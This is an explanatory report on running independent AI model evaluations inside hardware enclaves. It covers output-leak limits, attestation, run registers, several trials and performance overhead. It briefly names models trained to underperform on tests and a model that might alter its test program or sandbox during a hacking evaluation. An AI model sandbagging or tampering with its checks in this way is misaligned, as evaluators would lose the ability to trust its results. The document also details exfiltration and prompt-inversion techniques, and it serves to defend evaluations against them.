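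Gloria Z (2026) is more hopeful. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* considers whether enclaves could help verify an international agreement on AI. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the post, which is by one of its fellows and doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. Gloria Z finds today's enclaves unacceptably vulnerable for this purpose, since the inspected country would have the chips in its own buildings, but calls the security problems "numerous and fixable". To fix them, Gloria Z proposes years of adversarial testing and open chip designs that rival parties can examine.

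The post offers less assurance about the manufacturers' root keys. Whoever controls one can certify a false signing key without possessing any chip, and could presumably give that key the number of a chip on the evaluator's list. This attack would leave no interposer or broken seal to find. Gloria Z knows of no settled solution.

ANSSI and Gloria Z disagree less than their tones suggest, because ANSSI advises people who must choose a system now and Gloria Z asks what engineers could build. An evaluator that must hide its questions from a state today should keep those questions off any machine the state can reach, unless they are homomorphically encrypted.

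## How much can leave with the results, and what do the results prove?

Even an enclave that nobody could break into has to release a result. An offline runner's report leaves on a drive, and encrypted computation ends with the two sides revealing a score. Whoever wrote the software could try to hide other data in that result, such as the evaluator's questions or part of the model.

### What fits inside an output limit

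*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial that ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, inside an enclave. Suppose the hospital group's model is the same size and stores each parameter in one byte. The evaluator has expanded the dosing test to 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens each, and each token takes four bytes.

| Item | Calculation | Size |
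|---|---|---|
| Weights | 744 billion × 1 byte | 744 GB |
| All the prompts | 1,000 × 200 × 4 bytes | 0.8 MB |
| A pass-or-fail mark for each prompt | 1,000 × 1 bit | 125 bytes |
| Total score | One of 1,001 values | About 10 bits |

If the enclave can send out at most 1 MB per run, stealing the weights takes 744,000 runs, or about 2,000 years at one run a day. The limit needs some margin because thieves can compress weights more than companies normally do. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) explains that a thief can accept decompression that is too slow and computationally demanding for running a service. Even if compression made the file a hundred times smaller, the theft would take about 20 years.

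The same 1 MB can hold the entire test. Cutting the limit to 100 KB wouldn't help, because text compresses well. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which language models compressed Wikipedia text to about a tenth of its size. At that rate, the 1,000 prompts would take up 80 KB. A thief who needed only the meaning of each question could have a model shorten it before compressing it, which in the paper's experiments reduced model-written text to 3% or 4% of its original size. Patients' notes are just as exposed, since a 250-token note is 1 KB before compression.

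Limits on bulk transfers don't protect anything small, but they are still worth having. Anthropic lists controls on outgoing bandwidth among its protections for model weights.

The limit should therefore depend on who receives the output. The evaluator already has the questions, so output that only the evaluator can read can leak the model or patients' notes but not the test. Output that only the hospital group can read can leak the test but not the model or the notes. The enclave can encrypt a separate output for each side, giving the hospital group only a score and the evaluator somewhat more. In the framework that Trask and colleagues used for the Gemini pilot, the two sides agree on who will get the result before the code runs. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that took part in the pilot, decrypted the model's responses and marked them, so full responses left the enclave but went to people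 who were already handling the prompts.

Weights may be easier to steal through a model's ordinary replies than through a test, because a company that sells access to its model sends out far more data in those replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a 1 TB model whose servers send out roughly that much data every day. Somebody who controlled the servers could hide the whole model in the replies in about a day. The paper proposes rerunning replies on a separate, trusted server and flagging words that the model was unlikely to choose. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this left room for hidden data in less than 0.5% of the traffic, which would stretch the theft to over 200 days.

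### Small outputs that reveal a lot

Some evaluators ask for a model's confidence in each possible next word. These token probabilities can reveal details of the model itself, because the model calculates them from a much shorter list of internal numbers, which leaves a pattern in the probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives a procedure for working out the length of that list and the parameters of the model's output layer from enough of these probabilities.

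Token probabilities can also reveal the prompt. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a second model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the answer's token probabilities. For Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 51% of the prompts in one test set word for word, and 60% of a set of coding prompts, where the best earlier method had recovered 17%. It did worse with a newer Llama model, and recovered only 13% of a set of conversational prompts. A dosing question with a long patient history would probably be harder still.

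The attacker has to query the same model many times to train a second model, and the hospital group can query its own model as often as it likes. If its engineers asked for token probabilities to help with debugging, they might be able to reconstruct questions that the enclave hid from them.

Ten yes-or-no answers can leak something useful from a strong model, but much less than the headline figure in the compression study by Rinberg and colleagues suggests. A small model, Claude Haiku, asked the much stronger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about each problem. On the easier benchmarks, this fixed 23% to 72% of the problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger model had solved. However, Haiku fixed 19% to 67% when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from thinking again.

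### How leaks add up over many runs

There is a simple upper bound on what a run can reveal. If a run can end in N ways that the recipient can tell apart, it reveals at most log₂ N bits, and k runs reveal at most

k × log₂ N.

A total score out of 1,000 can carry about 10 bits. One compressed question is about 80 bytes, or 640 bits, so a malicious program would need 64 runs to leak one question by falsifying the score. If it could falsify all 1,000 individual marks, it could leak about one and a half questions per run.

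N has to include everything the recipient can observe. If the program can choose the second within an hour when it releases the score, the timing alone carries log₂ 3,600, or about 12 bits, which is more than the score carries. A deliberate crash also carries information.

Leaks can add up without any malicious code. Suppose the hospital group gets its score on 30 questions about blood thinners, and the next day gets its score on the same set without the warfarin question. If the model answers the same way both times, the group can work out its mark on the warfarin question by subtraction. The group could also make small changes to its model and keep whichever version scores higher. After enough rounds, the model would fit this particular test, even though nobody at the hospital had read a question.

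### Output rules

The basic rule is to release only agreed fields. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* suggests a standard summary for reports under the EU's AI rules that would include the model version, the evaluators' level of access, the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities and the statistical tests. Most of these fields can have a short list of permitted values. A free-text comments field would defeat the rule, since it could hold several test questions.

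If the summary breaks the score down by topic, each topic needs a minimum number of questions, perhaps 20. The two sides should also fix the topics for the year, because overlapping groups allow the subtraction described above.

Rounding scores to whole percentages loses very little useful information. For a model that gets about 80% right, chance moves a score on 1,000 questions by more than a percentage point, so the decimals are meaningless. A whole percentage has 101 possible values, so it reveals at most 6.7 bits. Twelve monthly runs reveal at most about 80 bits, or 10 bytes, which is an eighth of the size of one compressed question. Adding random noise to the score would also hide small differences in one run, but somebody who repeats the test can average the noise out, so this protection also requires a limit on the number of runs.

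A fixed release time, such as noon the next day, removes the timing channel. It also prevents the hospital group from watching the score build up and ending a bad run early.

A human reviewer would notice a patient's name in an answer, but not data hidden in the choice between "reduce" and "lower". The hospital group wants to review the answers to check that no patients' notes get out, but anyone who reads "cut the warfarin dose by a third when starting amiodarone" can guess the test question. If transcripts have to leave, a reviewer from outside both organisations should read them.

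Finally, the enclave needs a cap on the total it releases across runs. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), an early draft submitted for discussion as an internet standard, notes that attestation shows where a calculation happened but not whether a particular release should be allowed. In its design, each output stays unusable until it passes a protected check of its destination and the record of earlier releases. It must be impossible to roll that record back, or an administrator could restore a snapshot and regain the full allowance.

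### A plan that both sides sign

The two sides can write all these rules into one plan, which lists the inputs, every step of the calculation and what each side receives. Both sign it, and the enclave runs only that plan. A step can be code or an instruction to a named open-weight model, for example to mark written answers.

The last step should be a short piece of ordinary code that checks the format of the output. A language model is a poor choice for this because text in a question or an answer could cause it to release information it shouldn't. If the final code can output only "pass" or "fail", and does so at a fixed time, no more than one bit leaves, even if the marking model or another earlier step failed.

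A signed plan takes effort to negotiate. The filter will also sometimes block a legitimate result, so the plan needs an appeals procedure. The enclave should log every appeal, because a dishonest party could appeal repeatedly to learn what the filter lets through.

Signing a plan normally means reading the code, which is a problem if the code is secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. The enclave then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, such as those that add or multiply arrays of numbers, and none that can open a network connection. This blocks the other ways for data to leave, but hidden arithmetic could still alter the model's answers to encode other information, which is another reason to keep the results small.

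### Looking inside the model without taking it away

Letting only small results leave is a problem for evaluators who want to study how a model works. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) stress that this kind of study is important for uncovering hidden risks. Tlaie, of the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, has designed a system that would allow such study. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, evaluators could record the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it produces an answer), change them to see what happens, and follow which parts of the network handle each token. Access and egress controls restrict and monitor what evaluators take away.

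Activations take up a lot of space. If a model has 80 layers and each produces 6,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, one 200-token question generates 192 MB, which is 240 times the size of the whole test. An output limit high enough to let raw activations out would be too high to protect anything else. The evaluator should analyze the activations inside the enclave and take out only the conclusions, for instance that a simple classifier could detect from them when the model was guessing, and how often the classifier was right.

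Tlaie's later paper, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, includes a formal threat model and an egress pipeline that "bounds extraction risk", though its abstract gives no figure for the bound. The paper describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but evaluator access to the model's internals as a design that still needs to be built and tested. The later trial on GLM-5.1 is a start on that work. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclave, report speed figures, which don't show how much information a determined evaluator could get past the controls.

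### Four claims behind one score

Suppose the hospital group announces that its model scored 84% in an independent test. A reader will probably assume four things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the evaluator tested this model, that it used these questions, that it ran this code, and that doctors are now using the same model.

| Evidence | This model was tested | These questions were used | This code ran | The public product is the same model |
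|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed score | On the signer's word | On the signer's word | On the signer's word | No |
| Hash of the weights | Only if trusted software computed it while loading the model | No | No | Only if somebody can also hash the weights in use |
| Attestation | Only if the attested program reports the weights' hash | Only if the program reports the questions' hash | Yes, if the hardware is sound | No |
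| Later spot checks | No | No | No | Yes, for the period and servers they cover |

Attestation provides most of the proof, but the usual measurement covers only the software, not the files it loads later. The program therefore has to hash the weights and the questions itself and include both hashes in the signed result. *ManaTEE* (Sun and Choi) describes TikTok's version of such a result. In its example, the report's nonce field holds the model's hash, which is the same in every run and so can't by itself show that the report is fresh.

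A hash of the weights doesn't identify everything that affects the answers. The hospital's model also has standing instructions, sampling settings and a connection to a drug database, and a change to any of them could change a dose. The result should include a hash of these too.

To support the claim about the questions, the evaluator can add random text to them and publish a hash of the combined text before the test. When it retires the questions a few years later, it can publish them with the random text, and anyone can confirm that they match the hash and judge whether the questions were fair.

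A claim that particular code ran is weaker if nobody outside the company has read that code. In the Gemini pilot, replacing all of Google's proprietary components with open ones would have taken too much engineering, so nobody could inspect or allow-list all the code. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. They also note that outsiders can't reproduce builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build includes private signing keys.

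A correctly reported score can also mislead. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealed chips that could prove a model's test result without revealing the model. They say that making tests robust against models trained to underperform is a very difficult open problem. The hospital group has no reason to want a low score on dosing, but a company whose model might help people build weapons would want a low score on a test of that ability. Every hash and signature could be correct even if the model had been trained to underperform.

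### Checking the product afterwards

McCann-Sayles and Verma say one benefit of an enclave is that auditors know they are testing the correct weights. Auditors can know this only if somebody has established which weights are correct. The hospital group could submit a careful, slow model for the test and give its doctors a cheaper one. It might also switch models for innocent reasons, such as a monthly update.

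An inspector could hash the weights on the hospital's servers, but would have to be sure that those servers were the ones answering the doctors. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a way to check past work instead. Devices on the network record what the owner's machines do. The owner keeps the recordings and gives the verifier only signed hashes. Later, the verifier picks some recordings at random, and the owner must submit them to a secure environment for checking. The owner can't alter the chosen recordings undetected, because they would no longer match the hashes.

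This would suit the hospital group, whose doctors' requests contain patients' details, because the evaluator would need to learn only whether the answers matched the tested model. If a different model had answered 5% of requests, 50 random checks would find at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues compare several ways to do this check. The verifier can rerun the tested model with the same random seed and compare the replies token by token. In work they cite, this method distinguished a model from a copy compressed to four bits per parameter almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Other methods compare fingerprints of the model's internal activity, but a dishonest company could write any reply it liked and compute a matching fingerprint afterwards. Statistical comparisons need only ordinary access to the public product. They can show that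 two models behave alike over many replies, but not where a particular reply came from.

Token probabilities would help here because they can identify the model that produced them. But the hospital group would have to release them, which would expose its model's output layer.

### Publishing only the best run

All four claims can be true of a score that is still misleading, because the owner may have chosen it from many. Suppose a model gets 80% of dosing questions right on average, and each run uses a fresh set of 400. The standard deviation of the score is

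√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400) = 2 percentage points.

If the pass mark is 83%, the model has about a 7% chance of passing in one run. In ten runs, it has about an even chance of passing at least once. One laboratory tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard. The best score from 27 runs of this model would average about 84%.

Signatures don't prevent cherry-picking. Sun and Choi mention cherry-picked results among the worries that ManaTEE should address, but the signed result they describe doesn't show how many other runs there were. A hospital group with 27 genuine signed results could publish one and delete the rest.

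A register of runs shows which ones are missing from the reported results. The evaluator's key service already numbers every run, because the questions can't be decrypted without the service. If the evaluator publishes the list, anyone who sees a score from run 27 can look up the other 26. Each run should have a score, a documented crash or a note that no result arrived. The note is needed because whoever launches an enclave can switch it off, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. One crash in 27 runs could be bad luck, but nine would need an explanation.

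The evaluator could also cheat, for example by deleting the runs in which a model it disliked did well. To reveal such deletions, each log entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that removing an entry breaks the chain, and the hospital group can keep its own copy of the log. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* also describes a tamper-evident log kept outside the enclave.

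The register covers only runs that used this evaluator's keys. The hospital group could still test the model on its own dosing questions as often as it liked, which is an acceptable part of development. But it could also hire three evaluators and publish only the most favorable result, or submit the same model under another name. A register shared among evaluators would reveal the extra evaluations. Listing a hash of the weights with each run would reveal the renamed model, unless the group changed a single parameter to get a new hash. The simplest protection is for both sides to agree before the test which run will count.

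## Does private testing work in practice, and at what cost?

Signed plans and registers of runs are useful only if two organisations can run a test together in an enclave. A few have tried, and so far it has worked on a single machine, usually with a modest loss of speed. Agreeing on what the machine will run seems to be harder than running it. The trials provide much less evidence about whether the questions would stay secret from an owner determined to get them.

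### Five questions for GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, in which OpenMined tested its PySyft software in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). Nothing in the trial was secret. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

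Each organisation kept its files on its own server and published a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock files, then submitted it with rules for how an enclave could use each side's files and who would receive the result. Both organisations reviewed and approved the code. Their servers then sent the encrypted model and questions to the enclave, which used an H100 GPU on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The enclave ran the test, returned the result to the researcher and shut down. Mock files would suit the hospital group too, because the evaluator could debug its runner on a fake prescribing model before running it on the real one.

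The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%.

The trial showed that staff at two organisations could follow the steps and get a result, but not whether either organisation would trust the enclave with something valuable. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would usually want to hide. Each organisation had to let the other's traffic through its firewall to connect the servers, which the hospital's IT department would be right to question. Participants complained about the amount of technical detail and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

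### A fuller protocol on slow hardware

*Attestable Audits*, by four researchers at the University of Cambridge, covers more of what a real test needs. Its protocol has three stages, and each takes place in an enclave:

1. **Prepare.** The owner loads its model, and the enclave makes a compressed copy and signs a statement linking the copy to the original. An owner whose model already fits in the test enclave can skip this stage.
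2. **Audit.** The owner loads the encrypted model, and the evaluator loads its encrypted questions and marking code. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and publishes one overall result in a public log, with hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
3. **Use.** The model answers its ordinary users from an enclave, which attaches a signed statement to each reply. The statement shows that the reply came from the model with the published result.

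The third stage would let a doctor's computer check automatically that the model answering today was the one that passed the dosing test.

The researchers tried the protocol on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. They used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations. The enclaves they rented from Amazon had no GPU, so they compressed the model to four bits per parameter and ran it on ordinary processors.

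| | Enclave with four processor cores | Four cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Exam questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave reduced the speed by only about 10%. The price doubled because the researchers had to rent a larger machine to get four cores for the enclave, and most of the remaining added cost came from the lack of a GPU. At the paper's prices, running in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as running on a GPU. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 21.7 times, because it compares the GPU with ordinary processors outside an enclave.

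Even so, the costs are small. If each of the hospital's 400 questions needed a 300-token answer, the enclave would take about 18 hours and cost $7, compared with ten minutes and 15 cents on the GPU.

The drop in accuracy is a bigger problem than the price. The researchers attribute it to the compression and a smaller context size, which limits how much text the model can consider at once. The enclave didn't cause it, since the compressed model did about as badly outside. The signed statement from the first stage proves where the compressed copy came from, but not that it would recommend the same dose of warfarin as the full model. The hospital group should therefore pay for a machine that can hold the full model.

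One team played every role in this experiment, and the published protocol leaves out replay prevention and key rotation, which a real service would need. Everyone also has to trust Amazon, which supplies both the enclave and the cloud. The researchers suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' enclaves so that readers can choose which signature to trust. That would make a false result harder to pass off, but a flaw in any one of the enclaves could leak the questions and the weights, so an evaluator that cares most about secrecy should use just one.

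### Unused prompts for Gemini

The 2026 pilot was the first of these trials in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google introduced as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family. AVERI tested it on prompts from MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

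The test ran on a single virtual machine in Google's cloud, protected by Intel's TDX, with one H100 GPU. AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. Using reserve prompts was sensible because an enclave can't protect prompts that have already leaked. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

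In the approval process that Trask and colleagues describe, one party launches and pays for the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other privileges. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software. The owner can supply a mock model for the evaluator to write code against, or name a standard interface. Both sides then upload their private files and code, redacting any parts of the code they want to hide. Each side reviews the visible parts of the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved.

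After marking the answers, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's summary of AVERI's own pilot report by Carly Tryens. Nobody published a safety score. Trask and colleagues don't give the number of prompts, the running time or the cost either, so outsiders can't judge how large the test was or whether it found anything an ordinary test would have missed. The technical report's 30 authors all come from the participating organisations, and half list Google as an affiliation.

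The pilot's main achievement was institutional. In a 2024 trial, two organisations rehearsed the process with public files. Two years later, Google's security and legal staff allowed proprietary weights into an enclave with an outside organisation's test, and MLCommons risked prompts that it could not make secret again if they leaked. OpenMined calls this the central milestone that the earlier trial did not reach.

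### Google as model owner, host and verifier

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI accepted, in the pilot, some proprietary code it couldn't inspect. AVERI therefore couldn't use the enclave's list of approved functions to rule out that one of Google's own functions copied the prompts somewhere.

Outsiders also could not reproduce the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the build process, but AVERI still had to trust that the measured system was built from the published code.

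The most important weakness of the pilot is that Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud, also signed and verified the attestation report through its own services. Trask and colleagues would ideally have each participant check the chip manufacturer's signature independently, without relying on a central service. A dishonest Google could have used its own service to sign a false report for an ordinary server, without needing an interposer or a stolen signing key.

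There is no sign that Google did anything like this, and the pilot still protected the prompts better than an API would have. An engineer on the Gemini team presumably can't issue false reports from the cloud division's attestation service, and prompts inside an enclave are much less likely to end up in an ordinary log by accident. These protections matter because careless or curious staff are probably the most common threat to a benchmark. But Isaac and colleagues' claim that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is too strong if "Google" means the whole company.

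The 2024 trial was stronger in this respect, although it used only five questions. It ran on Microsoft's cloud, and services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the enclave, so neither Anthropic nor the UK institute had to vouch for itself. Google would probably be reluctant to send Gemini's weights to a competitor's cloud, so a more realistic improvement would be to let the evaluator check Intel's and NVIDIA's evidence directly.

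### Why it costs more to look inside a model

In a 2026 trial, Pour Demain studied the activations of GLM-5.1, recording them with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. The model ran on eight H200 GPUs in an enclave from the company Tinfoil. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for Tinfoil, report that the enclave made ordinary inference 6.7% slower and inspection with vllm-lens 33.4% slower.

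The difference comes from the connection between the processor and the GPU. The GPU calculates at almost full speed in an enclave, but the processor sends it hundreds of instructions for each token, and every instruction crosses an encrypted link. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found that sending one instruction to a newer GPU, the B200, took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode.

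Ordinary software avoids most of the delay by recording the sequence of instructions once. The processor then sends one instruction per token, which makes the GPU replay the recording. In an artificial test with about 181 instructions per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the instructions separately, but only 4% longer with a recording.

Vllm-lens can't use a full recording. It attaches small pieces of Python code, called hooks, that copy out the activations as each layer runs, and the GPU skips this code during a replay. The tool therefore makes the processor send every instruction separately. To check this explanation, Tinfoil ran the standard software without recordings or hooks, and the enclave slowed it by 33.1%. The hooks account for very little of the difference.

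McCann-Sayles and Verma give the overall range for inspection as 33% to 38%. The upper figure, 38.3%, appears to come from a second model that they don't name. The timings for that model put the enclave's cost in proportion:

| | Outside an enclave | Inside an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference, with recordings | 0.445 s | 0.494 s |
| No recordings, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s |
| Inspection with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s |

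Inspection took 3.5 times as long as ordinary inference even with the enclave off. An evaluator that can tolerate that slowdown can probably tolerate private inspection too. The gap should also shrink if somebody rewrites vllm-lens to use recordings for every layer the evaluator isn't studying.

### Is the overhead really under 5%?

Trask and colleagues give the overhead of their set-up as less than 5%. That figure comes from a blog post NVIDIA published in 2023, when H100 enclaves were new, and wasn't measured in the Gemini pilot. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reports a similar overhead, below 7% for most typical queries and almost none for larger models and longer texts.

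A more recent test on the same type of Google machine had worse results. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran two open-weight models with and without confidential mode. With confidential mode on, total output fell 15% for Mistral-7B, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second, and 17% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower figure.) Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token.

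Gemini runs on Google's own software, which may handle the encrypted link better, so the pilot's overhead could still have been under 5%. Nobody has published a measurement that would show whether it was.

Results for newer chips vary even more. NVIDIA reports small performance losses for a 397-billion-parameter model on its B300 GPUs. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports increases in time per token ranging from about 1% to more than 100%.

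| Source | Hardware | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* | One GPU of the H100's generation | Under 7% for most queries |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15–17% fewer tokens a second |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | Eight H200s | 6.7% slower; 33.4% with inspection |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | One to eight B200s | 1–3% with well-configured software; 30–40% with standard software |
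| *The Serialized Bridge* | B300 | 13–27% fewer tokens a second; about 1% under light load |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0–7.5% fewer tokens a second |
| Verma and Drean | B300, one or eight GPUs | About 1% to 118% more time per token |

Software explains much of this spread. *The Serialized Bridge* found that matrix multiplication, the main work of a language model, ran at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300, so "under 5%" fairly describes the loss in the calculation itself. The larger losses come from programs that send many small messages between the processor and the GPU, or that expect to do other work while a message is in transit. Programmers can fix much of this, and NVIDIA had already adapted the software behind its low figures.

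Several of these measurements come from companies that sell enclaves or the chips inside them, which is a reason for some caution about the lowest numbers, though one of these companies, Tinfoil, also published the highest number.

Even a high overhead is tolerable for a single test. If the 400 dosing questions normally took an hour, a 30% overhead would add 18 minutes. The evaluator can reduce the overhead by sending many questions at once. When Verma and Drean ran the model Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with unadapted software, confidential mode added 118% to the time per token for a single short request, but 49% for 32 simultaneous long ones. Loading the model can also take longer than expected. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load in confidential mode with the default program, but 8.4 seconds with one written for enclaves.

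The overhead matters more to a company that runs its whole product in enclaves, as the last stage of *Attestable Audits* requires. If each GPU produces 15% fewer tokens, the company needs about 18% more GPUs to serve the same customers.

### Lawyers, reviewers and engineers

Trask and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to double-blind testing is now the human work of legal agreements and code review, rather than computing overhead. This is probably true, but their evidence is thin. They cite the 2024 trial, in which people spent about 23 minutes discussing and approving the test for every minute the machines spent moving files and running it.

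We can't infer much about a real test from that ratio, because GPT-2 and five rows of data need hardly any computation, while a test with thousands of long answers could run for days under the same approval. The 28 minutes also exclude the most time-consuming human work, which is obtaining each organisation's internal approvals, because timing began when everyone was already on the call. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues planned to judge the method partly by how long those approvals took, but they don't report that time.

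A rough calculation still supports the claim. Suppose a lawyer, a security engineer and a code reviewer on each side spend two working days on the hospital test. That comes to 96 hours, or $9,600 at $100 an hour. Even if a machine with eight protected GPUs cost $50 an hour, $9,600 would rent it for eight days, and 400 dosing questions should take a few hours at most. Computation would cost more than staff time only for very long tests, such as thousands of agent runs.

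The claim leaves out engineering work, such as replacing the proprietary functions in Gemini's code. Accepting unread code also made the review cheaper. An evaluator that read all the code, rebuilt the operating system and checked the chip's evidence itself would get a stronger guarantee, but at a much higher cost.

Nobody has yet openly paid the full price of a private test. MINT Research quotes AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, as saying that AVERI took no compensation for the pilot. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts API credits from several, including Google DeepMind. OpenMined thanks the funder Coefficient Giving for supporting the work over several years. Grants and staff time aren't invoiced, so a hospital group can't look up what a double-blind test would cost it.

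MINT Research reports that an Illinois law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028. Brundage has suggested that the companies could pay into a common fund or pay auditors they didn't choose.

Costs should fall when two organisations run repeated tests, because they can reuse the contract and the reviewed program. The savings will depend on how often the software changes, since every update produces a new measurement that both sides must approve. Trask and colleagues want standard checks that eventually need almost no human effort, which is what participants wanted in 2024 when they asked for a padlock.

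### Clusters, agents and second tests

Each trial so far has fitted on one machine. NVIDIA's confidential mode covers up to eight GPUs, and eight B300s together have about 2.3 TB of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters would fit with a little room for its working data. Anything much larger has to run on several machines, a case that recent speed studies barely cover. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* does not measure connections between machines, and describes them as likely to be harder to handle in confidential mode.

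Running a model across a large GPU cluster could reduce security as well as speed. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal proprietary information about the model. Each extra machine also needs its own attestation, and one compromised machine could expose the part of the model it holds. Trask and colleagues name clusters as their next step.

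None of the trials tested an agent with tools either. An agent usually works one step at a time, which is the slowest way to use a GPU in confidential mode. Both sides would also have to review every tool as well as the test program.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking. They suggest that if a model tried to change its test program or sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. But NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so a later change might go unnoticed unless something kept measuring the software throughout the run. The pilot didn't demonstrate this continuous measurement.

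The lack of a repeat test is a more serious gap, because the main reason to hide questions is to reuse them. AVERI used its reserve prompts on one model. Testing a later Gemini model on both those prompts and some unused ones could reveal a large leak. A second test would also show whether approval gets quicker.

The trials' reports also don't describe anyone trying to steal the secrets. The trials measured whether the test ran, how fast it ran and whether the participants were willing to go ahead. Before the hospital test, the two sides could load a fake model and 400 worthless questions into the enclave, then give a security company an administrator's password and a key to the server room and pay it to attack the enclave.
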